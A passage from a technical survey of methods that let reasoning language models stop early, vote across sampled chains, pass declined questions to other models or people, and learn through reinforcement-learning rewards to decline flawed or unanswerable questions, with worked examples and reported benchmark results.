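| Grade-school problems with a quantity removed | 3.8% / 69.8% | 5.4% / 70.9% | 4.5% / 32.2% |
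| Short word problems with various flaws | 2.9% / 46.8% | 5.5% / 48.7% | 0.6% / 8.6% |
| Competition problems with a premise removed | 1.1% / 71.2% | 3.2% / 73.4% | 20.7% / 61.5% |
| MMLU mathematics with the context removed | 0.8% / 66.4% | 2.6% / 75.3% | 12.9% / 39.9% |
| GPQA science with the context removed | 1.4% / 24.9% | 2.6% / 32.4% | 42.4% / 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, not mathematics, with the context removed | 4.8% / 24.6% | 6.0% / 31.3% | 23.7% / 10.9% |

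On the flawed mathematics questions, the two rules saved between 38% and 70% of tokens. They missed many of the short word problems because the chains often ended before the first check at 250 tokens. Detection rates were lower in science partly because removing the context doesn't always make a question unanswerable. GPT-5.4 Pro judged 43 of 50 such GPQA questions to be unanswerable, and the maximum rule's detection rate was 36% on those 43, compared with 31% on all 50.

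The averages also hide large differences between models. On the short word problems, the maximum rule wrongly stopped 14% of MiMo-7B's chains, almost three times the limit. It wrongly stopped none of the chains from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but it detected only 4% of the flawed questions given to that model. A designer should therefore check the rates of wrong stops and of detection for the model in use.

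Phrase counts transferred to new kinds of questions better than probes did. The researchers trained probes to detect flawed questions and set their thresholds on grade-school problems. On the competition and MMLU problems, the probes wrongly stopped 31% to 44% of well-posed questions, while the phrase rules stopped at most 6% for the same models. Davidov and colleagues report a more encouraging result on transfer, but they measured selective accuracy at a given share of declined questions, which depends on how a probe ranks chains. New questions can shift all of a probe's scores past a fixed threshold without changing that ranking.

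Even a rule that misses many flawed questions can be worth using. Suppose the maximum rule performs as it did on MMLU, with λ = 1 and r = 0.2, and that without it the model would get 80% of well-posed questions right and all flawed ones wrong. A false stop loses 0.4, because it replaces an answer with an average score of 0.6 with a decline that scores 0.2. Each detected flaw gains 1.2. The rule therefore raises the average score when more than about 1.2% of questions are flawed, even without counting the tokens it saves.

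### The three policies compared

| | Davidov and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | *Statistical Early Stopping* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to decline | The final answer is likely to be wrong | Confidence is behind schedule | Too many phrases about missing information |
| Can stop early to answer | No | Yes | No |
| Access needed | Hidden states | Token probabilities, for the main signal | Text of the chain |
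| Calibration data | Chains with graded final answers | Chains with graded forced answers throughout | Chains on well-posed questions |
| What the designer sets | Share declined, or r | A limit on each loss | A limit on false stops |
| Guarantee | Scores at least as well as never declining, if forecasts are exact | Losses stay within limits with high probability, if risk is monotone | False stops stay within the limit on average, for the maximum rule |
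| Main weakness | No reason to quit early without a token price | Schedule fails on longer chains | Misses flaws the model doesn't mention |

The policies solve different problems, so their results don't show which is best. Counting phrases about missing information may not catch a hard but well-posed problem that the model is getting wrong, because the chain may never include those phrases. The other two policies can miss a flawed question if the model invents the missing value and becomes confident in the result.

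The statistical guarantees also apply only to questions like those in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues found that stopping policies calibrated on one benchmark exceeded a 5% risk limit on another in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the risk back within the limit every time.

### A combined policy

A designer can combine the strengths of these methods by estimating the value of each of the three choices at every check. The pseudocode below learns those values from stored chains, working backward from the last check, and then uses them on new questions.

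```
SETTINGS
  r    value of declining
  λ    error cost
  c    price per token
  K    number of checks; the last leaves room for an answer before the cap

LEARN from stored chains with known answers
  At each check, save the signals, the forced answer and its grade.
  Fit p_k(signals), the chance that the forced answer at check k is right.
  For k = K, K−1, ..., 1:
      If k < K, fit C_k(signals) to the average of
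          result at check k+1 − c × tokens used between the two checks.
      For each chain, make the choice with the highest estimated value:
          answer:    p_k × (1 + λ) − λ
          decline:   r
          continue:  C_k   (not available at check K or once the chain has ended)
      Record what that choice actually earned as the result at check k.

RUN on a new question
  For k = 1, 2, ..., K:
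      Think until check k, or until the model ends its own thinking.
      If the phrase count is above its limit:
          DECLINE, and say what information is missing.
      Force an answer on a copy of the chain and read the signals.
      A = p_k × (1 + λ) − λ   (−∞ if there is no valid answer)
      C = C_k                 (−∞ if k = K or the model has finished)
      If A ≥ r and A ≥ C:   ANSWER with the forced answer.
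      Otherwise, if r ≥ C:  DECLINE.
      Otherwise:            CONTINUE.
```

The signals can include confidence in the forced answer, recent change in that confidence, a probe's prediction of the final answer and the number of tokens so far. The policy learns from the stored chains how much progress to expect by each check, so the designer doesn't have to choose the shape of a schedule. The phrase count has a separate rule because the stored chains may contain no flawed questions.

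The table shows how the policy might handle two chains, with λ = 1, r = 0.2, a check every 2,000 tokens and a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens. The values of continuing are invented.

| Chain | Tokens | Current-answer probability | Answer | Decline | Continue | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,000 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | Continue |
| A | 4,000 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.46 | Continue |
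| A | 6,000 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.68 | Answer |
| B | 2,000 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.41 | Continue |
| B | 4,000 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Continue |
| B | 6,000 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Decline |

Continuing can never be worth much less than declining, because the model can always decline at the next check. In this example, continuing is worth at most 0.04 less, which is the penalty for using 2,000 tokens. If tokens carried no penalty, only the phrase rule would cause early declines.

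The answer branch submits the answer already obtained from the copy, because trying to end the thinking in the original chain may not stop the model from reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the early exits it tested with Qwen3.5-4B. It also found that chains cut short usually justified their answers less well than full chains, even when the answers were right. A user who needs an explanation may therefore need a longer chain than one who needs only the answer.

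Forced answers use tokens too, so the token count for each interval should include them. Some serving systems must send the earlier reasoning to the model again for every forced answer, and Dong and colleagues count that computation as well. If resending makes checks use a lot of computation, the policy can force an answer less often and read the phrase count and a probe more often.

With few stored chains, the estimates will be noisy, and choosing the highest of three noisy estimates tends to favor one that is too high. The learning step therefore records what each choice actually earned instead of its estimated value. The guarantees of the separate methods do not carry over to the combination, so a designer who needs to limit wrong submissions has to calibrate the complete policy on questions not used to fit it.

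## Sampling several chains and passing declined questions on

The policies so far follow a single chain. A system can also run a question through the model several times and submit the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. Wald's test suits these final answers better than the steps of a single chain. Each chain starts again from the question, so an error in one can't affect another, and for a fixed question, model and settings, the final answers are independent draws from one distribution.

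The chains are sampled independently for a given question, but they are not independent given only the right answer, so the model may still make the same mistake in most of them. They also provide little evidence about how the model will do on other questions. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) distinguishes a claim about one prompt from a claim that a model is reliable on a task, which needs evidence from many prompts.

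### A vote between two answers

Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, A and B, and we want to know which it gives more often. We test a 60% share for A against a 40% share, with both error rates at 5%. Each vote for A multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for B divides it by 1.5. On a log scale, each vote adds or subtracts 0.405, and the stopping threshold of 0.95/0.05 = 19 becomes 2.94. Since 2.94/0.405 is about 7.3, sampling stops when one answer leads by 8 votes.

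If the true split is 60–40, this takes 37 chains on average and picks the less common answer 3.8% of the time. At 90–10 it takes 10 chains. If the split is exactly even, it takes 64 and then picks one answer as the more common, though neither is.

To let the test decline, we add a third hypothesis, that each answer has a 50% share, and start with all three equally likely. After a votes for A and b for B, the three hypotheses have weights of 0.6ᵃ × 0.4ᵇ, 0.5ᵃ⁺ᵇ and 0.4ᵃ × 0.6ᵇ. The probability of each hypothesis is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights.

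| Votes for A and B | A leads | Neither leads | B leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8–0 | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| 17–0 | 96% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 30–22 | 62% | 35% | 2% |
| 51–51 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 90–90 | 2% | 95% | 2% |

A lead of 8 is now weaker evidence after 52 votes than after 8, as in the earlier examples where the strength of the evidence was unknown. Reaching 95% confidence takes 17 straight votes for A, or 180 evenly split votes. Few systems could practically collect 180 votes, but a policy can decline with less than 95% confidence in a tie. If one of the two answers is right, submitting at 51–51 is worth about 0 at λ = 1, so the policy should decline once the likely gain in r from further votes is too small to justify collecting them.

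### What sequential voting saves

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, a rule for ending a vote early. As given in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), the rule counts the votes v₁ and v₂ for the top two answers and treats the top answer's true share of the votes between them as following a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops when enough of that distribution lies above one half. At a 95% threshold, four votes are enough if all agree, but the top answer needs six if another answer has one vote.

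*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applies Wald's test to the top two answers instead. Lee, Qi and colleagues objected that Adaptive-Consistency does not account for checking the votes repeatedly. The table compares both rules with always sampling 40 chains.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, 40 chains | Adaptive-Consistency: accuracy / tokens saved | ConSol: accuracy / tokens saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
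| AIME 2024, o3-mini at low effort | 70.0% | 70.0% / 47.9% | 80.0% / 63.9% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at medium effort | 90.0% | 90.0% / 62.8% | 90.0% / 84.8% |
| AIME 2024, o3-mini at high effort | 96.7% | 96.7% / 64.6% | 96.7% / 84.5% |
| GPQA, o3-mini at low effort | 68.2% | 67.2% / 70.1% | 66.7% / 86.2% |
| Grade-school problems, GPT-4o mini | 94.2% | 94.2% / 82.8% | 93.5% / 88.6% |

The rise from 70% to 80% is a difference of only three problems. The savings are large because ConSol's published settings in effect stop sampling once one answer leads by three votes. If the true split is 60–40, the answer with that lead is the more common one only 77% of the time, but this rises to 98% at 80–20, and most questions had a clear favorite.

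ConSol has a lower threshold for concluding that no answer dominates, but with these settings two tied answers would need more than 1,200 votes to cross it, and the cap is 256 chains. Even if they crossed it, the algorithm would return the leading answer. On one AIME problem, a variant of the method drew 63 chains, and the winning answer got 9 votes while the next three got 6 each. The winning answer was correct, so a rule that declined when the lead was small would have lost it.

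A system can stop sooner if it has an estimate of how lopsided the votes usually are. In *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026) learn this from the model's past questions. With two answers and a favorite whose share is p, the lead required for 95% confidence is ln(19)/ln(p/(1 − p)), rounded up. The required lead is 8 votes at 60%, 4 at 70% and 2 at 90%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, their method used 23% to 32% fewer chains than Adaptive-Consistency at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, it stopped after a single chain for two of the three models, which saved over 80%. A policy that can decline would gain little from stopping after one chain, since one vote can't show whether the question is hard.

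When the answer is chosen by counting votes, the number of chains needed grows as the inverse square of the gap between the top two answers' vote shares, so halving the gap quadruples the number. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, reduce this number by using the probability of every answer option at the end of each chain, instead of only the option the model picks. On a multiple-choice benchmark, this took 46.4% to 95.6% fewer chains than counting votes. They also prove that the advantage disappears if every chain ends with all the probability on one answer. Welch and colleagues' work on token probabilities suggests that long reasoning chains may often end this way, so reasoning models may gain less.

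Customers who pay for each chain also have to trust the provider's count. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate extra answers and charge for them while making each one look necessary under the stopping rule.

### Votes that can end in a refusal

*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sequential voting a working rule for stopping early and declining to answer. The rule estimates the gap between the top two answers, subtracts a margin for chance, and declines if it calculates that the remaining budget could not settle the vote.

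The test used 80 grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B, and at most 16 chains per problem. The rule answered 65 problems, 61 of them correctly, and used 6.2 chains on average. A majority vote over all 16 chains answered every problem and got 71 right. At λ = 1 and r = 0, the rule scores 57 and the majority vote 62. Because the rule declined 15 problems, it outscores the majority vote if r is above one third, or somewhat less if we also count the chains saved.

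These tests used a margin without a proven error limit. The version with proofs would need about 1,960 chains to certify a leading answer with a gap of 0.4, and about 21,800 with a gap of 0.2. Certification can take fewer chains when answers are concentrated. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of certifying an answer that is not the model's most common one, however often the system checks the votes. It also has to rule out a more common answer that hasn't appeared yet. On emergency-room cases, it certified an answer from Qwen3-30B at least 98% of the time, after about 12 chains on average. It has no way to decline, so when the answers are scattered it keeps sampling until the budget runs out.

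### Agreement on a wrong answer

A certificate of this kind identifies the model's most common answer, and Ota and colleagues stress that this is separate from whether the answer is right. When the most common answer is wrong, more votes lower accuracy while raising the computed confidence. For example, if a single chain gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote that stops at a lead of 8 is right only 3.8% of the time.

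Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had Qwen3-8B answer medical exam questions eight times each. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On the harder MedXpertQA, all eight agreed on 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight matching answers end the 60–40 test with a computed confidence of 96%, but submitting the unanimous answers on MedXpertQA scores −0.58 on average at λ = 1.

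Past results can correct the average. If unanimous answers on such questions have been right 21% of the time, the policy should use 21% instead of 96%. But the votes can't show which unanimous answers are wrong, so Wang and colleagues look for other evidence. The model writes search queries that might support a different answer, the system retrieves documents, and the model answers eight more times after reading them. Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed on 14.0% to 26.5% of the questions where it had been wrong and on 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed no majority answers.

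Most of the wrong answers survived this challenge. The researchers combined it with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a 15% limit on the error rate. On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. At λ = 1, answering every unanimous question scores higher than this stricter policy unless r is above about 0.62. If r is 0, the stricter policy scores higher only when λ is above about 4.3.

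A check that doesn't rely on votes could also recover correct answers that came second in the vote. In their CommonsenseQA tests, Huang and colleagues found that the right answer was the model's most common answer on 87.6% of questions and among its two most common on 93.3%. On about 6% of questions, then, the right answer came second, and more voting would only add support for a wrong one.

### A short test followed by a longer one

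When a vote is too close, the system can run a larger test instead of giving up. Lalitha and Javidi (2016), in *Reliability of Sequential Hypothesis Testing Can Be Achieved by an Almost-Fixed-Length Test*, study a two-phase test. The first phase takes a fixed number of observations and rejects both hypotheses if the result falls in a middle zone. The second phase runs only if that happens. It collects a larger set of new observations and decides from those alone.

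With the independent checks that are right 70% of the time, the first phase could run nine checks and accept the majority answer if at least six agree. A 5–4 split, which occurs about a quarter of the time, would lead to 19 new checks, decided by simple majority.

| Test | Average checks | Most checks | Wrong verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of checks | 19 | 19 | 3.3% |
| Two phases | 13.7 | 28 | 3.3% |
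| Wald's test, lead of four | 9.3 | No limit | 3.3% |

The second phase provides more than half of the saving from fully sequential testing, and the user waits for at most two rounds. The system can run nine chains at once and, if necessary, another 19 together, whereas Wald's test may require checking the votes after every chain.

The advantage grows as the required error rate falls. For these checks, the error rate of a fixed test eventually shrinks like e^(−0.087n), where n is the number of checks. For Wald's test it shrinks like e^(−0.339n), where n is the average number of checks, so Wald's test eventually needs about a quarter as many. Lalitha and Javidi prove that a two-phase test can come as close as we like to Wald's rate, and here the second phase must be about four times as long as the first.

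With a wide middle zone, the first phase gives a wrong verdict only when the evidence is strongly misleading. If that phase is long enough, the evidence rarely lands in the middle zone, so the longer phase adds almost nothing to the average test length. The proof assumes independent observations with known distributions and concerns very long tests. The method also can't help when the model favors a wrong answer, because new chains from the same model will favor it too.

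### Passing declined questions to another model

The second phase could instead use a different model. In November 2025, Mohamadi, Wang and Li, in *Honesty over Accuracy*, built such a cascade from five versions of the small model Qwen3-1.7B, which they had trained on logic puzzles with error penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0. The most cautious version sees each puzzle first. If it replies "I don't know", the next most cautious one tries, and the first actual answer ends the process. (Their abstract describes the order as one of decreasing risk tolerance, but the tolerance rises from each version to the next.)

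The cascade got 88.1% of puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 model runs per puzzle. The boldest version alone got about 84% right. At λ = 1, the cascade scores 76.6 points per 100 puzzles. The version trained with a penalty of 1 scores at least 74.5 by itself, because it declined 19.5% of puzzles and got at most 3% wrong. If each declined puzzle is worth more than about 0.11 points, running that version once and passing its declined puzzles to the fallback is better than the cascade.

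Mohamadi and colleagues also tried asking the same version again whenever it declined, which they call self-cascading. With up to 64 attempts, the version trained with a penalty of 1 got 92.5% of puzzles right, up from 77.5%. The share it declined fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while the share it got wrong rose from 3% to 7%. A majority vote over 64 attempts got only 79.5% right, largely because "I don't know" was still the most common answer on the puzzles the model usually declined.

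Asking again until the model answers has the same flaw as a policy with an upper exit and no lower one. If a model correctly declines an unanswerable question 95% of the time, the chance that it answers at least once in 64 independent attempts is 96%. The puzzles in the experiment all had solutions, so the results don't show this problem. A designer could allow only a few attempts, or skip further attempts when the model has identified missing information.

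### How the next stage sets the decline value

If declining passes a question on, its value depends on what happens next:

r = (share right) − λ × (share wrong) + (share declined again) × (value of declining there) − price.

All three shares refer to the questions that the current stage declines. Suppose a small model can pass questions to a larger one, which can pass them to a person. At λ = 1, a person who gets 80% right and charges the equivalent of 0.4 is worth 0.2, as before. Of the questions the small model declines, suppose the larger model gets 50% right and 10% wrong and declines 40%, at a price of 0.05. For the small model,

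r = 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.43.

The one-shot threshold is therefore 71.5% for the small model and 60% for the larger one. If the penalty for using the larger model were 0.30 instead of 0.05, r would fall to 0.18 and the small model's threshold would fall to 59%.

This gives a reason to put cautious models first, since more models remain to take the questions an early model declines. It also makes it hard to justify ending with a version that always answers, as Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade does, when errors carry a penalty. At λ = 1, always answering is optimal only if declining is as bad as being wrong. If the final fallback is worth 0, the last model should decline whenever its confidence is below 50%.

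The success rate must be measured on declined questions, which are usually harder than average. If the person who gets 80% of all questions right gets only 60% of the declined ones right, handing over is worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the larger model should answer whenever it is at least 40% sure. In the self-cascade, 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones give a next-stage success rate of about 79%, which is worth 0.58 before any deduction for the extra attempts.

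The success rate can also depend on what the system hands over. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. If a wrong tentative answer lowered the person's success rate from 80% to 66%, the value of that handover would fall from 0.2 to −0.08. A system that doubts its answer may therefore do better to pass on the question without it.

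### Reporting why there is no answer

If a system declines a question without giving a reason, the person or system that receives it next has to find out what went wrong. BARS reports that a question is "infeasible within budget". Liu and colleagues say this describes their rule and its budget and doesn't imply that the question has no answer. An engineer can respond by allowing more chains or switching models. The medical system in *Unanimously Wrong* would pass a clinician the documents that challenged its answer and a record of any disagreement among its samples. The researchers have not yet measured whether clinicians find this information useful.

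The reason a model declines a question can determine where the question should go next. Suppose half of a model's declined questions are merely hard and half lack information. A larger model gets 80% of the hard ones right but invents an answer to every one that lacks information, and each call to it subtracts 0.05 from the score. At λ = 1, sending it every declined question yields an average of 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = −0.25. If the first model labels the questions that lack information, the system can ask users for the missing facts and send only the hard questions to the larger model, which yields 0.55 for each hard question. If asking a user is worth 0.2, the average rises to 0.375.

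## Training a model to decline

The policies so far add a rule to a model without changing its weights. A developer can instead train the model to decline, using reinforcement learning with the value of each outcome as the reward. A ternary reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Since r = 0 here, a calibrated model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its confidence is above the one-shot threshold of λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% at λ = 1 and 91% at λ = 10.

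Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does not seem to be enough to make models decline when they should. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions from three benchmarks with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong scores −9.1 per question, compared with 0 for declining everything.

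### Bold and cautious versions of one model

In November 2025, Mohamadi's team trained Qwen3-1.7B with ternary rewards on the logic puzzles from their cascade. Each puzzle has five to seven characters, each of whom either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model has to work out who does which. The training runs differed mainly in λ, which ranged from 0 to 20.

With λ = 0, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, 2 or 5, it declined 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, and it got at most about 3% of all puzzles wrong. With λ = 10, it got fewer than 1% wrong, and with λ = 20, it declined every puzzle.

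Declining every puzzle scores 0, but the model could do better than that at an error penalty of 20. The version trained at λ = 10 scored 56 points per 100 puzzles when the researchers applied the penalty of 20. The harsher penalty had prevented training from finding a policy that the same model could learn. The λ = 10 run nearly failed in the same way. After about 80 updates, the model was declining 97% of the easier puzzles, and that rate didn't fall back to 10% until about update 300.

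A later version of the paper adds tests of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of the MATH benchmark. The scores below are points per 100 problems, calculated from the reported rates.

| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89% | 11% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 88% | 6% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

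Each penalized version scores best at the penalty it trained on. The most cautious version gives about 25 fewer right answers per 100 problems than the λ = 1 version and 3.5 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if λ is above about 7.

A single model that could follow any stated penalty would be more convenient than separately trained versions. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying λ during training and writing its value in the prompt. The share of problems it declined rose by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained versions. For now, a developer who needs to change the penalty for errors may have to train another version.

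### How a penalty can stop practice

In November 2026, Chen and Li argued that penalizing errors can hold back a model that is still weak. Their argument starts from the usual training method, in which the model tries each problem several times and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

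Suppose a model tries a hard problem eight times, giving five wrong answers and three times no answer. If only right answers earn a reward, all eight attempts score 0, so none is above or below the average and the model learns nothing from the group. With λ = 1, each wrong answer scores −1 and the average is −0.625. The unanswered attempts are then 0.625 above the average and the wrong answers 0.375 below it, so training makes the model less likely to submit an answer, but it doesn't teach the model how to solve the problem because none of the attempts solved it.

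Across all groups for a problem, declining earns more than the average reward when less than λ/(1 + λ) of the submitted answers are right. *KARL* (2026) reports that, under rewards of 1, 0 and −1, groups with only wrong and declined attempts mostly determine what a model learns about declining. If the model declines in every attempt in a group, the rewards are all equal again and the model learns nothing from that group.

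Chen and Li formalize this as a race between attempting and improving. Let a be the share of problems the model attempts and q the share of attempts that succeed. They change over training time at these rates:

rate of change of a = a(1 − a)[(1 + λ)q − λ]

rate of change of q = κ(1 + λ) × a × q(1 − q)

The term in square brackets is the average score of an attempt, so attempts become rarer while it is negative. The success rate always rises, but more slowly when attempts are rare. The ratio κ sets how fast the model learns to solve problems relative to how fast it learns whether to attempt them.

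At λ = 1, attempts lose points until q passes 50%. If κ = 0.5, Chen and Li's exact condition for recovery simplifies to

starting a > (1 − 2q)².

A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts therefore recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 50%, its attempt and success rates both eventually approach 100%. If it starts at 25%, its attempt rate falls toward zero and its success rate stalls at about 31%, an outcome Chen and Li call starvation. A model with a 10% success rate would need to start above 64%, and one with a 40% success rate above 4%. The minimum also depends on learning speed. For the model with a 20% success rate, it falls from 36% to 20% if κ doubles and rises to 59% if κ halves.

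With λ = 0 and no reward for declining, the model recovers from any starting point. But a reward for declining has the same effect as the equivalent penalty, so starvation is possible again at λ = 0 when r = 0.5.

Chen and Li chose the equations for illustration and did not fit them to real training runs, so the equations show how starvation can happen but not how often. They also work through another standard set of learning equations, in which right answers always come to dominate and a penalty makes them more common at every point in training.

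*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related collapse. Suppose a model answers with probability s. Any update to its tendency to answer changes s in proportion to s(1 − s), which is close to zero when the model almost always declines. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The penalty's pull back toward answering contains the same factor, so it fades along with the reward signal.

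The collapse happens only when answering every question loses points on average and the same parameters affect whether the model declines many different questions. Within ten updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, as the λ = 10 logic-puzzle run did.

Che and colleagues also found that a common training setting can cancel the effect of λ. The setting divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt out of eight answers and the other seven decline, a right answer scores +√7 (about 2.65) and a wrong one −√7, whatever the penalty. A model that rarely answers therefore has an effective threshold of 50%, even if the designer set λ = 20. Neither the logic-puzzle experiments nor Chen and Li's used this division, so it cannot explain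 their results.

### Right answers first, calibration afterward

Chen and Li's remedy, Tail-CRC, separates learning to solve problems from deciding which answers to submit. They train the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within the token cap and 0 otherwise, and force an answer if its thinking runs too long. Then they freeze the weights, run the model on new problems with known answers, and use the results to set a cutoff for submitting.

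The cutoff applies to a score based on token surprise. A token's surprise is −ln of the probability the model gave it, so it is near 0 for an expected token and high for an unlikely one. Tail-CRC averages the surprise of the most surprising tenth of the tokens the model writes after it stops thinking. Suppose that in a 20-token answer, 18 tokens had a probability of 0.99, one had 0.3 and one had 0.1. The two most surprising tokens have surprises of 1.20 and 2.30, so the answer scores 1.75. The geometric mean of all 20 probabilities would be 0.83, which hides the two unlikely tokens.

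Measuring surprise only in the final result works less well, because a model can write a wrong whole number with near certainty after a shaky derivation. On Omni-MATH with a 4,000-token cap, surprise in the final result had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for Tail-CRC's score. Using only the top tenth of tokens matters less, since the average surprise of all the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones better than Tail-CRC's score in half of the 36 combinations of model, problem set and cap.

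Chen and Li set the cutoff from the scores of the wrong answers. With 300 calibration problems and a 6.5% limit on wrong submissions, the cutoff is the 19th lowest of these scores, and the system submits only answers that score below it. At most 18 wrong answers in the calibration set pass, and the expected wrong-submission rate on similar new problems is at most 19/301, or 6.3%. This bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular cutoff can have a higher rate. In tests across models, caps and two risk limits, the wrong-submission rate met the limit in 28 of 36 cases.

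The table compares four ways of training Qwen3-8B. Each model was trained for 50 updates and tested with a 4,000-token cap. Scores are at λ = 1 and r = 0, before and after calibration with the 6.5% limit.

| Problems | Reward in training | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens | Score | Calibrated score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | Right answers only | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% | 22.5 | 26.8 |
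| DAPO | Error penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% | 19.2 | 19.6 |
| DAPO | Penalty of 1 and an option to decline | 33.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| DAPO | Error penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% | 18.2 | 21.8 |
| Omni-MATH | Right answers only | 29.3% | 30.3% | 36.2% | −1.0 | 10.8 |
| Omni-MATH | Error penalty of 1 | 25.0% | 19.7% | 52.7% | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Omni-MATH | Penalty of 1 and an option to decline | 20.0% | 21.0% | 44.3% | −1.0 | 8.3 |
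| Omni-MATH | Error penalty of 0.25 | 23.0% | 29.0% | 43.3% | −6.0 | 7.0 |

On DAPO, the model trained with a penalty of 1 solved barely more problems than the untrained model, which got 28.6% right when forced to answer. Training on right answers alone added 12.8 points but also raised the share of wrong answers. After calibration, the model trained this way had the highest score on both DAPO and Omni-MATH. Its margins on DAPO are clear, but most of those on Omni-MATH are small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Li also trained each penalized version only once.

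These results look more like stalled learning than starvation. When the researchers forced the untrained model to answer, 73% of the answers it submitted on DAPO were right, well above the 50% threshold, so attempts could lose points only on the harder problems. During training with the penalty of 1, the model kept attempting problems but did not learn to finish more of them. The share of attempts that ran out of tokens barely changed, from 64.9% to 62.7%, while in one of the runs without a penalty it fell to 47.3%.

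The two papers also used different rewards for exceeding the token cap. In Chen and Li's experiments, declining and running out of tokens both earned 0, so the reward gave the model no incentive to decline rather than run out. Even with an explicit option to decline, it declined on only 0.6% of the DAPO problems. In the logic-puzzle experiments, the penalty for exceeding the cap was half the penalty for a wrong answer, and "I don't know" had no penalty. This may partly explain why those models learned to decline openly.

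### Rewards for noticing missing information

Training can reward a model for recognizing when a question lacks information. Two methods teach the model to act on this early in its reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues, who ran the comparison with people on unanswerable questions, call theirs the SURE reward. As in that study, another model finds the first sentence that mentions missing information. If this is sentence k out of n, the reward is

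0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

A model that mentions the gap in sentence 10 and declines after 40 sentences receives a reward of 0.625. If it declines after 12 sentences, the reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the trained models mostly shortened their reasoning chains instead.

The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They report that abstention improved by 14.7% on average and reasoning chains became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 percentage points.

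| Reward | Tokens, unanswerable questions | Tokens, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original models) | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
| Correct outcome only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correct outcome and a length penalty | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| SURE | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions, so rewarding the correct outcome accounts for much of that gain. SURE's main advantage is shortening reasoning chains without the damage a plain length penalty does. About 60% of its training questions were unanswerable, far more than most systems would receive, so a developer should check whether the trained model declines ordinary questions too often.

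Judge-Then-Solve, by Gu and colleagues, moves the decision about whether to answer to the start of the reasoning chain. The model first writes a short audit of the given information and labels the question answerable or unanswerable. If it chooses "unanswerable", it has to stop and decline. The researchers taught the model this format with 1,091 examples and then used reinforcement learning.

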